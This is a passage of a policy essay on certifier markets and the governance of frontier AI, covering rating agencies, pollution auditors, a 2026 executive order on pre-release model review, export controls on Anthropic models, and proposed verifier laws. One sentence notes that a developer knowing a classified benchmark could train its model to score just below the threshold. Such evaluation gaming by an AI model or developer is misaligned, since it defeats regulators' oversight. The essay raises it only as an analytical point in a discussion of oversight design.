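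The fall in the number of notified bodies was only one cause of the delays. The regulation demanded more work per device, and the pandemic made factories hard to inspect. British notified bodies lost their status when the United Kingdom left the single market. Many manufacturers applied late or sent incomplete files. A parallel regulation also raised the share of diagnostic tests that need a notified body from less than a tenth to about four fifths, and the same experts had to do much of that work.

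Adding certifiers did not solve the problem by itself either. The EU had about 50 notified bodies under the new rules by 2025, more than twice as many as in 2021, and the Commission still concluded that the system was too slow and expensive. In December 2025 it proposed replacing the five-year limit on certificates with periodic reviews and reducing notified bodies' involvement with lower-risk devices. Both changes would reduce the demand for certifiers' time. It is harder to say whether the 2017 regulation has prevented injuries, because so many devices still had old certificates.

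### Did more certifiers mean weaker standards?

The best-known evidence that competition can corrupt certifiers comes from Fitch's growth into a serious rival to S&P and Moody's. *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) compared industries by how much market share Fitch had gained. S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings in industries where Fitch had gained more, and those ratings tracked bond yields less closely and predicted default less accurately. These findings fit the reputational theory of gatekeepers.

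Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) dispute this result in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*. They argue that Fitch's market share and the level of ratings both depend on industry characteristics, and they find no sign that competition inflated ratings once they account for this. Fitch did not enter industries at random, so neither study can settle the matter completely.

Some entrants seem to have improved ratings. Until the late 1980s, A.M. Best was almost the only agency rating US insurers. When S&P entered the market, it required more financial strength for a similar rating, according to Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips (2012) in *Information Effect of Entry into Credit Ratings Market*. Strong insurers had a reason to get the stricter rating because it set them apart from weaker ones. In *Can Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies Improve the Information Quality of Issuer-Paid Rating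 Agencies?*, Xia (2014) found that when Egan-Jones began to rate a company that S&P already covered, S&P's ratings became more responsive to the company's credit risk. Egan-Jones earned its money from investors, who lose money by relying on inflated ratings, and they could compare its ratings with S&P's.

These findings are less contradictory than they look. A new certifier can compete for clients by being lenient or for users' trust by being accurate. Which strategy works better depends on who chooses the certifier and whether they want an accurate assessment.

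The users of a rating may not want to know how risky an investment is, as recent experience with insurers shows. American insurers must hold more capital against riskier investments, and they often use ratings to work out how much. An insurer therefore benefits from a high rating on a bond it owns, as does the borrower. Many of these ratings are now private. The agency gives a private rating only to the issuer or a limited number of others (Callahan, 2025, *Private Ratings in Focus as Private Credit Market Grows*). Small and medium agencies issue more than 80% of the private ratings on insurers' investments.

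The insurance regulators' association, the NAIC, compared such ratings with assessments by its own securities office. According to press reports reprinted in an *ESMA public response annex*, a submission to the EU's securities regulator, the smaller agencies' grades were notably higher on average. Kroll called the research "statistically unsound" and accused Fitch of promoting it to win business. Both agencies have a commercial interest in the dispute, and a gap between two sets of grades does not by itself show which set is wrong. Only defaults can show that, and they may take years. But regulators still have reason to worry, because both borrower and investor gain from lenient ratings and outsiders can't inspect them.

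SEC examiners have also found direct signs of pressure. One small agency's performance measures encouraged analysts to produce ratings as fast as possible regardless of quality, and seemed designed to meet sales targets. The agency dropped the measures, but examiners continued to see deficiencies. They found faults at large agencies too, so this does not show that newcomers are generally worse. Congress lets the SEC examine whether an agency follows its own procedures, but does not let it regulate those procedures or the substance of a rating.

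Rules meant to keep certifiers honest can make it harder for new ones to enter the market. An NRSRO may not issue a rating solicited by a client that supplied 10% or more of its revenue in the previous year. The rule barely affects Moody's, but a new agency may have so few clients that one of them reaches the limit. The SEC gave KBRA, a newer agency, temporary exemptions, which helped it grow but exposed it to the conflict of interest that the rule exists to prevent.

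A common test standard, like those that OSHA's laboratories use, gives a certifier less room to be lenient but does not remove the temptation. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined about 28 million vehicle emissions tests in New York State, where the law fixes the test and private garages carry it out. Garages with more competitors nearby passed more vehicles, and they were more likely to lose customers whose cars they failed. Drivers want their cars to pass, and most of the exhaust is breathed by other people. An AI developer may be in a similar position if the people its model endangers are not its customers.

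The strongest evidence about cause comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had been choosing and paying their own pollution auditors (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*). The researchers randomly assigned auditors to one group of factories, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other inspectors repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report a factory as compliant when its pollution was above the limit, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much each contributed. But it shows that a regulator can keep many certifiers in a market without letting clients choose among them. Somebody must then set the fee, and a client with a slow certifier can't switch to another.

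## Government review of new AI models and its use as political leverage

A manufacturer in a dispute with one certifier can sometimes hire another, but an American AI developer can't choose a different government to review its models. Since June 2026, the federal government has examined new models before their release, under rules it has not published. It has also used export-control law to take two models off the market. Congress has never passed a licensing law for AI models, so it is unclear which of these steps the government had the power to take.

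### What Executive Order 14409 sets up

President Trump signed the order on 2 June, after Anthropic announced in April that its Mythos model was unusually good at hacking. Section 3 of the order sets out a sequence of steps for developers who agree to take part.

The National Security Agency (NSA) measures a model's cyber capabilities against a classified benchmark. After consulting other officials, the NSA's director decides whether the model is a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask for this decision while still building the model, but officials share their assessments only "as appropriate".

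The government gets access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer releases it to the "trusted partners" it has chosen with the government. The partners' early access is partly meant to let defenders fix their systems before attackers have the same tool. Elsewhere, the order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as possible users.

The order does not define "trusted partner" or limit how long partners may have exclusive access to a model. Just Security's essay *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that a model could therefore stay with the government and a few partners indefinitely. Press reports of a 30-day wait before public release left out this possibility.

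The government does not approve or reject a model at any step. The order's disclaimer of any mandatory licence covers only section 3, and another clause preserves agencies' existing legal powers, including the Commerce Department's power over exports. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a law firm's briefing, calls the arrangement "voluntary in form". A developer could decline to take part, but Commerce's export powers would still apply to it.

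### One withdrawal and one delayed launch

Commerce used that power ten days later. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026), filed in the nonprofit's lawsuit for the government's records, says the company had ninety minutes to comply. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

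Amazon had reported a weakness in Anthropic's models. Officials thought the findings raised national security concerns, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, could not persuade them otherwise, according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. A senior official called the export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the controls. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* quotes a researcher who had reviewed the findings and thought the testers had only asked what ordinary defenders would ask. Amazon's findings are not public, so outsiders cannot settle this disagreement.

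Commerce lifted its controls on the models in two stages. It first let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to organisations listed in an annex to a second letter, which Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* quotes. On 30 June, 18 days after imposing the controls, it lifted the rest.

Meanwhile, on 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. It said the government had requested the limited release, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, called "bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. The 12-day delay would be worth about $20 million to the large firm in the earlier invented example, so an official who can shorten or lengthen such a delay has something valuable to offer.

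### The unpublished framework

The order gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary framework, and they finished on time. On 4 August, White House staff went over it with invited companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would see the details and that the order does not require publication.

Most of what outsiders know about the framework's contents comes from people briefed on those meetings, whose accounts Protect Democracy summarises. The framework covers closed models with advanced capabilities that could threaten national security, but apparently does not define these terms clearly. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment where all access is logged and even the developer's employees face restrictions. Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review, so a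 developer may not know whose objection is causing a delay.

The framework exempts open models, as *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reported. This is odd on safety grounds, since nobody can retract an open model after its release. But the exemption spares many small developers the cost of review, and the best open models are some months behind the best closed ones. Nvidia staff also attended the meetings, and the company's chief executive, who champions open models, had met the president the week before. Axios reports those contacts but does not report that they led to the exemption.

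On 7 August, Protect Democracy requested the framework, the names of the trusted partners and the legal basis for the scheme. It sued on 1 September. On 30 October, the Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office that helps run the scheme, refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. The refusal came despite a September agreement, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

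The government withheld the records on its review framework but had to list them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that 28 of them are messages telling AI developers which trusted partners the government had cleared for early access. The first message dates from 25 June, more than a month before the framework was finished, and the last from 17 September. Officials were therefore deciding which organisations could use particular models before they had settled the rules. The government says the names derive from developers' confidential customer lists, so it seems that developers propose partners and officials clear them.

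The framework is a seven-page document, and the government is withholding it partly on national security grounds. But in August an official told Axios that something being unclassified did not mean the White House would broadcast it to everyone, and Protect Democracy took this to mean that the framework was unclassified.

The framework was still secret in early November. Starks (2026), in *Kirsten Davies to become national cyber director nominee*, reports that Jay Clayton became acting national cyber director later that month, after Sean Cairncross left and Davies briefly held the post. Outsiders cannot tell whether all three have cleared partners by the same criteria.

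### How review could reward allies and punish critics

The essay on the "Chokepoint State" makes the political argument most fully. It uses work by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who studied how states that control a crucial point in a network can cut others off from it. According to Just Security, the government in a Chokepoint State increasingly organises itself around such points to "reward allies, punish enemies, and set rules".

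The secrecy hides unequal treatment. A developer whose review drags on cannot tell whether its model did worse than a rival's or whether an official disliked what its chief executive said in an interview. An official could hint, without writing anything down, that friendlier public remarks would speed up the review.

Officials would often not need to hint at anything. A developer that has watched a competitor lose two models for 18 days may decide on its own to drop a lawsuit or tone down its criticism. This would leave no evidence of misconduct, because no official would have done anything.

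Leading developers may also gain from the arrangement. According to the essay, they can help choose the trusted partners and write the rules, borrow the government's authority, and keep potential competitors out. The essay treats the law firm A&O Shearman's advice that companies approach agencies early about becoming trusted partners as a sign of patronage. This is weak evidence, since a good lawyer would probably give the same advice about any new permit.

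*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, written by Conner for the left-leaning Center for American Progress, describes a hypothetical use of this power in an election. The administration could secretly make the Republican National Committee a trusted partner and reject the Democratic National Committee. Only Republicans would then have the newest models shortly before the vote.

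How much this would help them depends on how long early access lasts. GPT-5.6's partners had the model to themselves for 12 days, which might be enough to find weaknesses in an opponent's computers but probably not to change how a campaign works. Six months would be far more serious, and the order sets no maximum. The developer would also have to agree to the choice, and its staff might leak it. In Conner's other example, which needs fewer accomplices, the president could hold back one company's model while allowing a rival to launch, perhaps one in which his family has invested.

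### What is known about motive

Suspicion of the June order rests largely on an earlier dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. Since February the Pentagon has been trying to designate the company a "supply chain risk". According to Traders Union's *Legion LegalTech challenges U.S. order that cut Anthropic model access*, the dispute concerns Anthropic's refusal to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The two sides are litigating it in federal courts in Washington and California. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) calls the Pentagon's conduct retaliation. Allen writes for Protect Democracy, which is suing the administration.

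The quarrel with one department and the export control that another imposed about four months later are both documented, but nobody has published evidence that the first led to the second. The ninety-minute deadline and the order's very broad reach are consistent with a wish to punish Anthropic, but also with officials being frightened by a security report and knowing little about how the company checks its users.

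Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, argues that the government had not singled Anthropic out, since OpenAI's GPT-5.6 soon faced review too. Commerce also lifted the controls on Anthropic within three weeks, which a government trying to hurt the company had no obvious need to do. But the government treated OpenAI more gently, sending it a request before launch, whereas Anthropic received an order after its customers had come to depend on its models. Officials who had acted out of spite in early June would also have had a reason to review OpenAI by the end of the month, to look consistent.

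The most useful evidence would be Amazon's findings, along with tests of other companies' models that were on sale on 12 June. If those models had the same weakness and Commerce took no action against them, the order would be hard to explain on safety grounds. The Center for American Progress concedes that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Its case for limiting the power doesn't depend on whether the action was legitimate, because developers only have to think retaliation is possible to become more careful about whom they offend.

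### Replies to the critics

A model that can find and exploit software flaws may do serious damage within days of release. Christakis argues in *The Anthropic episode* that the June controls may have reflected a legitimate cybersecurity concern, but may also have been misguided or disproportionate. If the concern was sound, the government had to act before it could consult anyone or publish its reasons. This justifies an emergency power, but not keeping the reasons secret for months after the emergency is over.

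The government also has good reason to classify some of the tests. A developer that knew the NSA's questions could train its model to score just below the threshold, and attackers might learn from the questions where American systems are weak. But these risks come from publishing the contents of the benchmark. They hardly apply to the review deadline or the qualifications for trusted partners, which the government could publish while keeping the questions secret. Publishing the partners' names is harder to justify, because thieves could use the list to choose whose accounts to attack. The government could instead show the list to a court or a congressional committee, or publish it once the model is generally available.

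Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, attributes the trouble in June to a lack of institutions. The United States has no trusted, standard process for evaluating the security risks of frontier models and no proportionate remedies, so officials fall back on emergency export controls and "closed-door pressure". On this view, the lack of an institution leaves more room for capture, because someone in government will still decide what happens to a dangerous model after hearing from whichever companies can get a meeting at short notice. An agency with permanent staff and written procedures is harder to sway quickly and keeps records that others can later examine.

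Anthropic's position fits this argument. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* recounts that Amodei had called for "mandatory testing by a qualified third party" two days before the order. Rasser's reply, though, supports only an institution with real procedures. The August framework gave the government a standing review process, but officials from several offices run it under secret rules, and from outside it looks much like the closed-door pressure it might have replaced.

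### Legal limits on a state gatekeeper

Unlike a private certifier, which can generally turn away a client without giving a reason, an American agency needs authority from Congress for what it does. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, people harmed by an agency's final decision can usually challenge it in court, and judges will set the decision aside if it exceeds the agency's authority or lacks a reasoned explanation. The essay on the Chokepoint State predicts that courts would stop any compulsory permit scheme without a plausible basis in statute.

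These limits are much weaker when the government makes a request instead of issuing an order. OpenAI agreed to delay GPT-5.6, so there may be no final decision for a court to review, and Executive Order 14409, by its own terms, creates no enforceable rights. A request can still be unlawful coercion if it is backed by a threat. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court let the NRA pursue a claim that a New York regulator had pressured insurers to drop the group because of its views. But the NRA could cite specific conversations, and a developer that agrees to a request only because it remembers what happened to Anthropic would have none to cite.

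An export control is an order, but Congress has largely exempted decisions under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 from the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, including its provisions on judicial review. Commerce can also impose controls privately, by telling a single company that it needs a licence. An explainer in Just Security notes that Commerce has done this fairly regularly for semiconductor sales to China, and that it had not published its order to Anthropic or its reasons. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* calls export control the "least answerable instrument" the administration had. A challenger can still argue that Commerce went beyond the statute or violated the Constitution.

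Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer that had built its platform on Fable 5, sued on 23 June. It asked a federal court in Washington to vacate the order, according to The Next Web (2026), and argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the 2018 Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Spencer Fane, Legion's law firm, confirms in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) that Commerce lifted the controls a week later and that Legion then dropped the case, so the court never decided whether the order was lawful.

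A government can impose a restriction, get what it wanted and withdraw the restriction before a judge rules on it. In an earlier dispute, a company appealed over the State Department's policy of refusing the company's applications for licences to export defence goods. The department dropped the policy while the appeal was pending. The D.C. Circuit (2007), a federal appeals court, then dismissed the appeal as moot, meaning that there was nothing left to decide.

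Developers themselves may prefer not to sue a reviewer they will need again in a few months. Anthropic took no part in Legion's case and said it was grateful to the administration for working to resolve the matter quickly. thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #5* quotes someone who asks who outside the AI companies would have standing to sue, and who suggests it should matter that these are *language* models. If courts treated releasing a model as speech, the First Amendment would require any system of advance permission to have definite standards, quick decisions and prompt access to a judge. No court has ruled on this for frontier models.

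### Is using a hosted model an export?

The order to Anthropic also raised a narrower legal problem. Commerce treated access to Fable 5 from abroad as an export of the model, but the model ran on hosted servers. A user in Paris could get answers from it without the weights being sent there.

American export rules cover some transfers that never cross a border. If an engineer in California shows controlled technology to a foreign colleague in the next office, the law treats this "release" as a "deemed export" to the colleague's country. The Commerce Department seems to think that giving a foreigner access to a powerful model is similar.

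An essay for the Harvard Law Review blog rejects this comparison. Buyers of ordinary software get object code, the machine-readable version, and with enough work they can extract some of the underlying technology, but the export rules do not treat that possibility as a release. A user of a hosted model might train a copy on its answers, a process called distillation, but that also takes work, and the user never sees the weights.

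Rozenshtein, who considers the legal authority plausible, has suggested instead that some answers might themselves be controlled technology, if they contain information necessary to develop an item that the rules already restrict. The Harvard Law Review essay replies that the letter required a licence for the two models and did not mention individual answers or name any restricted item that the answers would help someone build. That seems a good objection to this letter, though Commerce could write the next one more carefully.

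If hosted access is an export, the Commerce Department can effectively shut down any American model with foreign users by sending its developer a private letter. Otherwise, the government loses its quickest way to compel a developer, and the August framework becomes closer to voluntary, though Commerce would still have more authority over a developer that sent its weights abroad. Chris McGuire notes in ChinaTalk that the Biden administration had already controlled exports of models, and that the Trump administration was not enforcing those rules when it imposed its own.

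### The MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals

Two proposals in Congress would write government review into law, though neither was law in early December 2026. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that both proposals and the revised FRONTIER Act would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None of the three would override stronger state laws.

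Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. The government would gain formal power over releases that it can now review only with the developer's consent. A developer could challenge a refusal in court, because it would be an official decision, unless Congress exempted such decisions from challenge, as it did for export controls. The scope for favouritism would depend largely on the procedure. An approval law without the safeguards that Congress gave credit rating agencies, such as a deadline and a hearing, could give the president more leverage. The regulator would also sit in the department whose secretary signed the order to Anthropic, and the president can dismiss that secretary at will.

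The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft with one Republican backer. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could follow a model's development and would have less need to rely on a report from another company. They would also learn a lot about the company's plans, and officials could misuse that information. The draft would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Because courts decide liability cases, an official could not offer to waive this penalty in return for a favour.

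The draft also goes well beyond the executive order in that the government could require limits on how fast capabilities grow. A limit aimed at one developer would give its rivals time to catch up. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, and until then developers would still be dealing with the unpublished framework and Commerce's private letters.

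## Licensed private verifiers and the terms on which they serve

A regulator can also leave testing to private companies and control which ones may do it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) points out that the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act both do this. Officials then have less direct power over a model, but the developer depends on a verifier that may owe it nothing beyond what their contract requires.

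### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, call this arrangement a regulatory market. The government sets an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. It licenses private regulators that can show they know how to achieve it, and requires every company in the industry to hire one. The regulators compete for clients by finding cheaper or less intrusive methods. If a regulator's clients cause too many accidents, it loses its licence, and this threat is supposed to stop regulators from competing by being lenient.

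The threat of revoking a verifier's license works best when accidents are common enough to count. Suppose the government would tolerate a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe per developer per year, and a lax verifier lets each of its two clients run a 5% chance. After three years, that verifier would still have about a 74% chance of a clean record. The government therefore has to judge verifiers by their methods, although it licensed them partly because it did not know which methods work.

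Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later worked on AI in the Trump White House, proposed a voluntary variant in 2025. A developer certified by a government-supervised private body would gain protection from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models. This would give developers a reason to take part, but it would also let a private body decide who gets a valuable legal privilege.

Fathom, which has promoted model legislation for independent verification, praises the FRONTIER Act for setting one public standard and licensing competing verifiers that can improve their methods. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, also prefers this approach to writing detailed technical standards into law. Their argument is strong where tests become outdated within months. But OSHA's laboratories all apply the same published tests, whereas each AI verifier would use its own,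 as rating agencies do. A developer could look for the verifier whose methods suit its models.

### The FRONTIER Act's verification section

The verification section of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers only "very large" frontier developers. Such a developer has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Over the past three years, it and its affiliates have also had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. Developers one tier below need only a yearly audit of whether they follow their own published safety framework, and the auditor must be competent and independent but doesn't need a licence. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill in July 2026, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending in committee.

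The verifier has a harder job than that auditor because it must judge whether the framework, the developer's governance and its monitoring are adequate. The bill's test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a foreseeable risk that the model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. Verifiers would have to estimate a model's benefits as well as its danger, and honest verifiers could easily disagree.

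To get a licence, a verifier submits a plan to an under secretary of commerce that sets out its benchmarks and methods, how it will keep them current, and its staff's qualifications. The under secretary must find every part of the plan adequate and the applicant independent of the AI industry. Under the bill, the under secretary must revoke a licence on certain findings, such as that the verifier's methods are obsolete or that it has lost its independence. The under secretary must also revoke it on finding that models the verifier assessed fall short of the standard, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out. The bill doesn't list overcharging, delay or excessive strictness as grounds for revocation, so a verifier can protect its licence by recommending more fixes than a model needs.

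Once hired, the verifier reports to the under secretary and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. The developer has 14 days to describe the steps it will take on the recommended fixes, and the verifier then has seven days to give an opinion on whether those steps are enough. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The under secretary can order extra assessments at any time, for instance to check whether the findings can be reproduced.

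None of these steps requires a developer to get approval before releasing a model. A developer can launch between reports, so the queue in the earlier invented example would not arise. An unfavourable report does not by itself stop sales, though it might deter insurers and hospitals. The verifier's strongest power is to refer a model to the secretary of commerce. It must do so within 72 hours if it decides that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, and the secretary may then suspend the model. Under the MONITOR Act, by contrast, release needs approval, so a slow verifier could hold up a launch.

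A developer facing suspension would have more protection than Anthropic had in June. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, a provisional order expires after 45 days, and a final one expires after 90 unless the secretary makes a fresh finding. The developer can request an expedited hearing, where the secretary must justify the order, and can then go to court. The summary describes this procedure as the only way for any federal body to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. Officials might still use export controls by citing another reason.

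If a catastrophe happens, the verifier that assessed the model can be sued only for death or serious physical injury caused by its willful misconduct, which the plaintiff must prove by clear and convincing evidence. Because property damage is excluded, a verifier that deliberately hid a flaw would owe nothing to companies that lost $2 billion in the resulting cyberattack. A verifier that complied with the bill and its regulations has a complete defence.

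This immunity is meant to ensure that someone will examine the riskiest systems, as a compulsory scheme requires. Brundage and colleagues warned that auditors with little capital may decline to do so. But the immunity leaves only reputation and the threat of revocation to keep a verifier careful. It does not cover a developer's complaint that a careless report drove away customers, though the bill gives developers no right to sue over such a report either.

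### Terms the bill leaves open

A very large developer must hire a verifier, but no verifier has to accept one as a client. The July text also sets no rules on fees or their publication, and no deadline for answering a developer's request to become a client. A verifier could reject a developer over a commercial dispute, or charge it twice what a rival pays for the same work. The under secretary could perhaps fill some of these gaps, since the bill authorises any other rules "reasonably necessary" to run the licensing system.

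The duty to hire a verifier begins one year after the under secretary first licenses one "with capacity to accept an engagement", and capacity has no bearing on the duty after that. If no verifier ever has capacity, the duty never begins, but a single verifier with room for one client starts the one-year period for every developer. A developer that has found nobody to hire by the end of that year breaks the law, even if it has tried, and faces a penalty of up to $1 million a day. Over a year, that is up to $365 million, or about a tenth of what a company at the spending threshold spends on AI. The same could happen to all the clients of a verifier that loses its licence, because the bill gives them no time to find another.

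The under secretary may require a licensed verifier to prepare a report for certain purposes, such as monitoring a significant change in risk. The clause does not limit this power to the verifier's existing clients, so officials could try to use it to assign a verifier to a developer that no verifier will accept. But the clause seems to be meant for following up earlier assessments, so this use would stretch it and leave open who pays.

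The FRONTIER Act provides no appeal from a verifier's findings. The Administrative Procedure Act does not obviously help, because a verifier is not a government agency, so the developer gets a hearing only if the secretary issues an emergency order. Verifiers have more protection, because the Administrative Procedure Act requires agencies to decide licence applications within a reasonable time and, in most cases, to give a licence holder a warning and a chance to fix the problem before revoking its licence. The FRONTIER Act sets no fixed deadline for licensing decisions, though Congress set one for rating agencies.

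Congress would get a yearly report from its auditor, the Government Accountability Office, on how many verifiers exist, whether they can meet demand and what keeps newcomers out. The report could reveal a shortage, but fixing it would take new rules or another law.

Trahan has since revised the bill and published a summary of the new version on 19 November, with the text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues report that Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill. The bill still relies on verifiers and sets no binding federal safety standards. Hashim and colleagues mention no new duties for verifiers to accept clients or limit fees.

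The clearest change concerns state law. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a three-year clause in a June draft that restricted state rules. The July text was narrower, a change that Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, welcomed in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. But that text still barred states from adding their own auditing rules for catastrophic risk. The revised bill drops that bar, so a developer might have to satisfy both a federal verifier and an Illinois auditor, who would both recruit from the same small pool of experts.

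### Connecticut, California and the European Union

The FRONTIER Act would make verification compulsory, so it does not need to reward developers for taking part. Connecticut's pilot and California's failed bill, SB 813, both relied on rewards.

| Scheme | Who must use it | Who approves certifiers | What approval brings |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Very large developers | US Commerce Department | No approval as such; hiring a verifier avoids penalties |
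| Connecticut pilot | Nobody | State consumer protection department, at most five | Evidence for the defence in injury and damage suits |
| California SB 813, early version | Nobody | State attorney general | A legal defence in such suits |
| EU AI Act | Providers of certain high-risk systems | Member states | Permission to sell |

California's reward would have been worth more than Connecticut's, because a jury can disregard evidence more easily than a legal defence. But the more a certificate is worth in court, the more a developer loses when a certifier refuses to grant one. Generous protection from lawsuits can therefore turn a voluntary certifier into a chokepoint. Connecticut's limit of five verifiers makes a pilot easier to supervise, but it would keep out a sixth firm, however good, even if most developers came to want the certificate.

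The EU's AI Act sets out the relationship between certifiers, which it calls notified bodies, and their clients in more detail. A notified body must give reasons for its decisions, and providers must be able to appeal. Its fees must take account of a small provider's size. When a body loses its designation, its certificates can stay valid for nine months in some circumstances, so its clients do not have to leave the market immediately. A provider must declare that it has not applied to a second body for the same assessment, and the bodies tell one another about refusals, which makes it harder to shop for a lenient one. A notified body may not sell consultancy that compromises its independence, and it needs liability insurance unless its member state accepts the liability. The Act does not, however, expressly require a body to accept every provider that applies.

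These terms have had little practical use so far, since member states were still designating bodies in May. An amendment in force since July postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as biometrics, and to August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. The delay gives member states time to designate more bodies before a rush like the one medical device makers went through, but it also leaves the new bodies with few clients to learn from. None of this applies to frontier models themselves, because the European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models directly.

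### Too few verifiers, or verifiers that need their clients

Developers may need outside auditors before any of these bills could take effect. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire one. Several companies may therefore be bidding for the same few audit firms at once, and those firms can choose their clients and set high prices.

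More verifiers would weaken that position but make each one more dependent on its clients. Suppose six very large developers each pay the same fee. A single verifier need not fear losing any of them, since they have nowhere else to go. With two verifiers serving three clients each, losing a client costs a verifier a third of its income. With six verifiers, each has one client and would lose all its income by driving that client away. To meet the 10% revenue limit that applies to rating agencies, a verifier would need at least eleven equal clients, and there may not be eleven very large developers.

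The July text reduces this conflict in one respect. An unfavorable report goes to the under secretary as soon as the developer gets it, so the developer cannot suppress it and pay for a more favorable one. The developer can still choose a verifier whose methods look undemanding, or replace a strict one at the end of its contract. A ban on pay that depends on the result covers only the yearly audit of developers' compliance with their own frameworks. The bill leaves verifiers' conflicts of interest to regulations, which will have to set out how a company can be independent of the AI industry while relying on its fees.

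The pollution audits in Gujarat suggest a way to deal with both problems. The under secretary could assign verifiers at random from those with capacity, pay them a fixed fee from a levy on developers, and use the power to order extra assessments to recheck some of their work. Verifiers would have no client to please, and because they could not refuse an assignment, no developer would go without a verifier. But assignment would remove the competition on price and method that regulatory markets were meant to create. An official who controlled the assignments could also send the harshest verifier to a company that had criticised the president, though a public lottery would make that much harder.

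### Compulsory insurance

Gabriel Weil, an American legal scholar, has argued for stronger liability for AI developers, backed by compulsory insurance. A developer would have to hold a policy that pays out if its model causes serious harm, instead of hiring a verifier. Insurers would inspect developers to set premiums, and safer developers would pay less.

An insurer has a direct reason to judge risk accurately, because it pays for its own mistakes. Suppose it sells $1 billion of cover to a developer it believes has a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe each year. The expected payout is $5 million a year. If the true chance is 2%, the expected payout is $20 million, so the mistake costs the insurer an average of $15 million a year. A verifier with the FRONTIER Act's immunity would pay nothing for the same mistake, at least until someone discovered it.

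This incentive stops at the policy limit. If the limit is $1 billion, an accident that does $100 billion of damage costs the insurer no more than one that does $1 billion, so the insurer has no financial reason to prevent the additional harm. Insurers also have hardly any past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a premium, so they might charge far too much or decline to offer cover.

If the law requires insurance, an insurer that refuses coverage becomes a gatekeeper too. American nuclear power stations must carry liability insurance, and they buy it from a single pool of insurers because few companies would take on so large a risk alone. An AI developer rejected by such a pool could not buy insurance elsewhere, and the pool could use its policy terms to dictate how the developers it does insure run their businesses.

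Motor insurance offers a partial remedy. Most US states require drivers to have insurance, and insurers there must share out the drivers nobody wants to cover, usually at higher premiums. This access duty does not force anyone to let a dangerous driver on the road, because the state can still take away the driver's licence. For AI, too, someone other than the insurers, either a public reviewer or a licensed verifier, would have to decide which models are too dangerous to run at any premium.

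### Langenbucher's proposals

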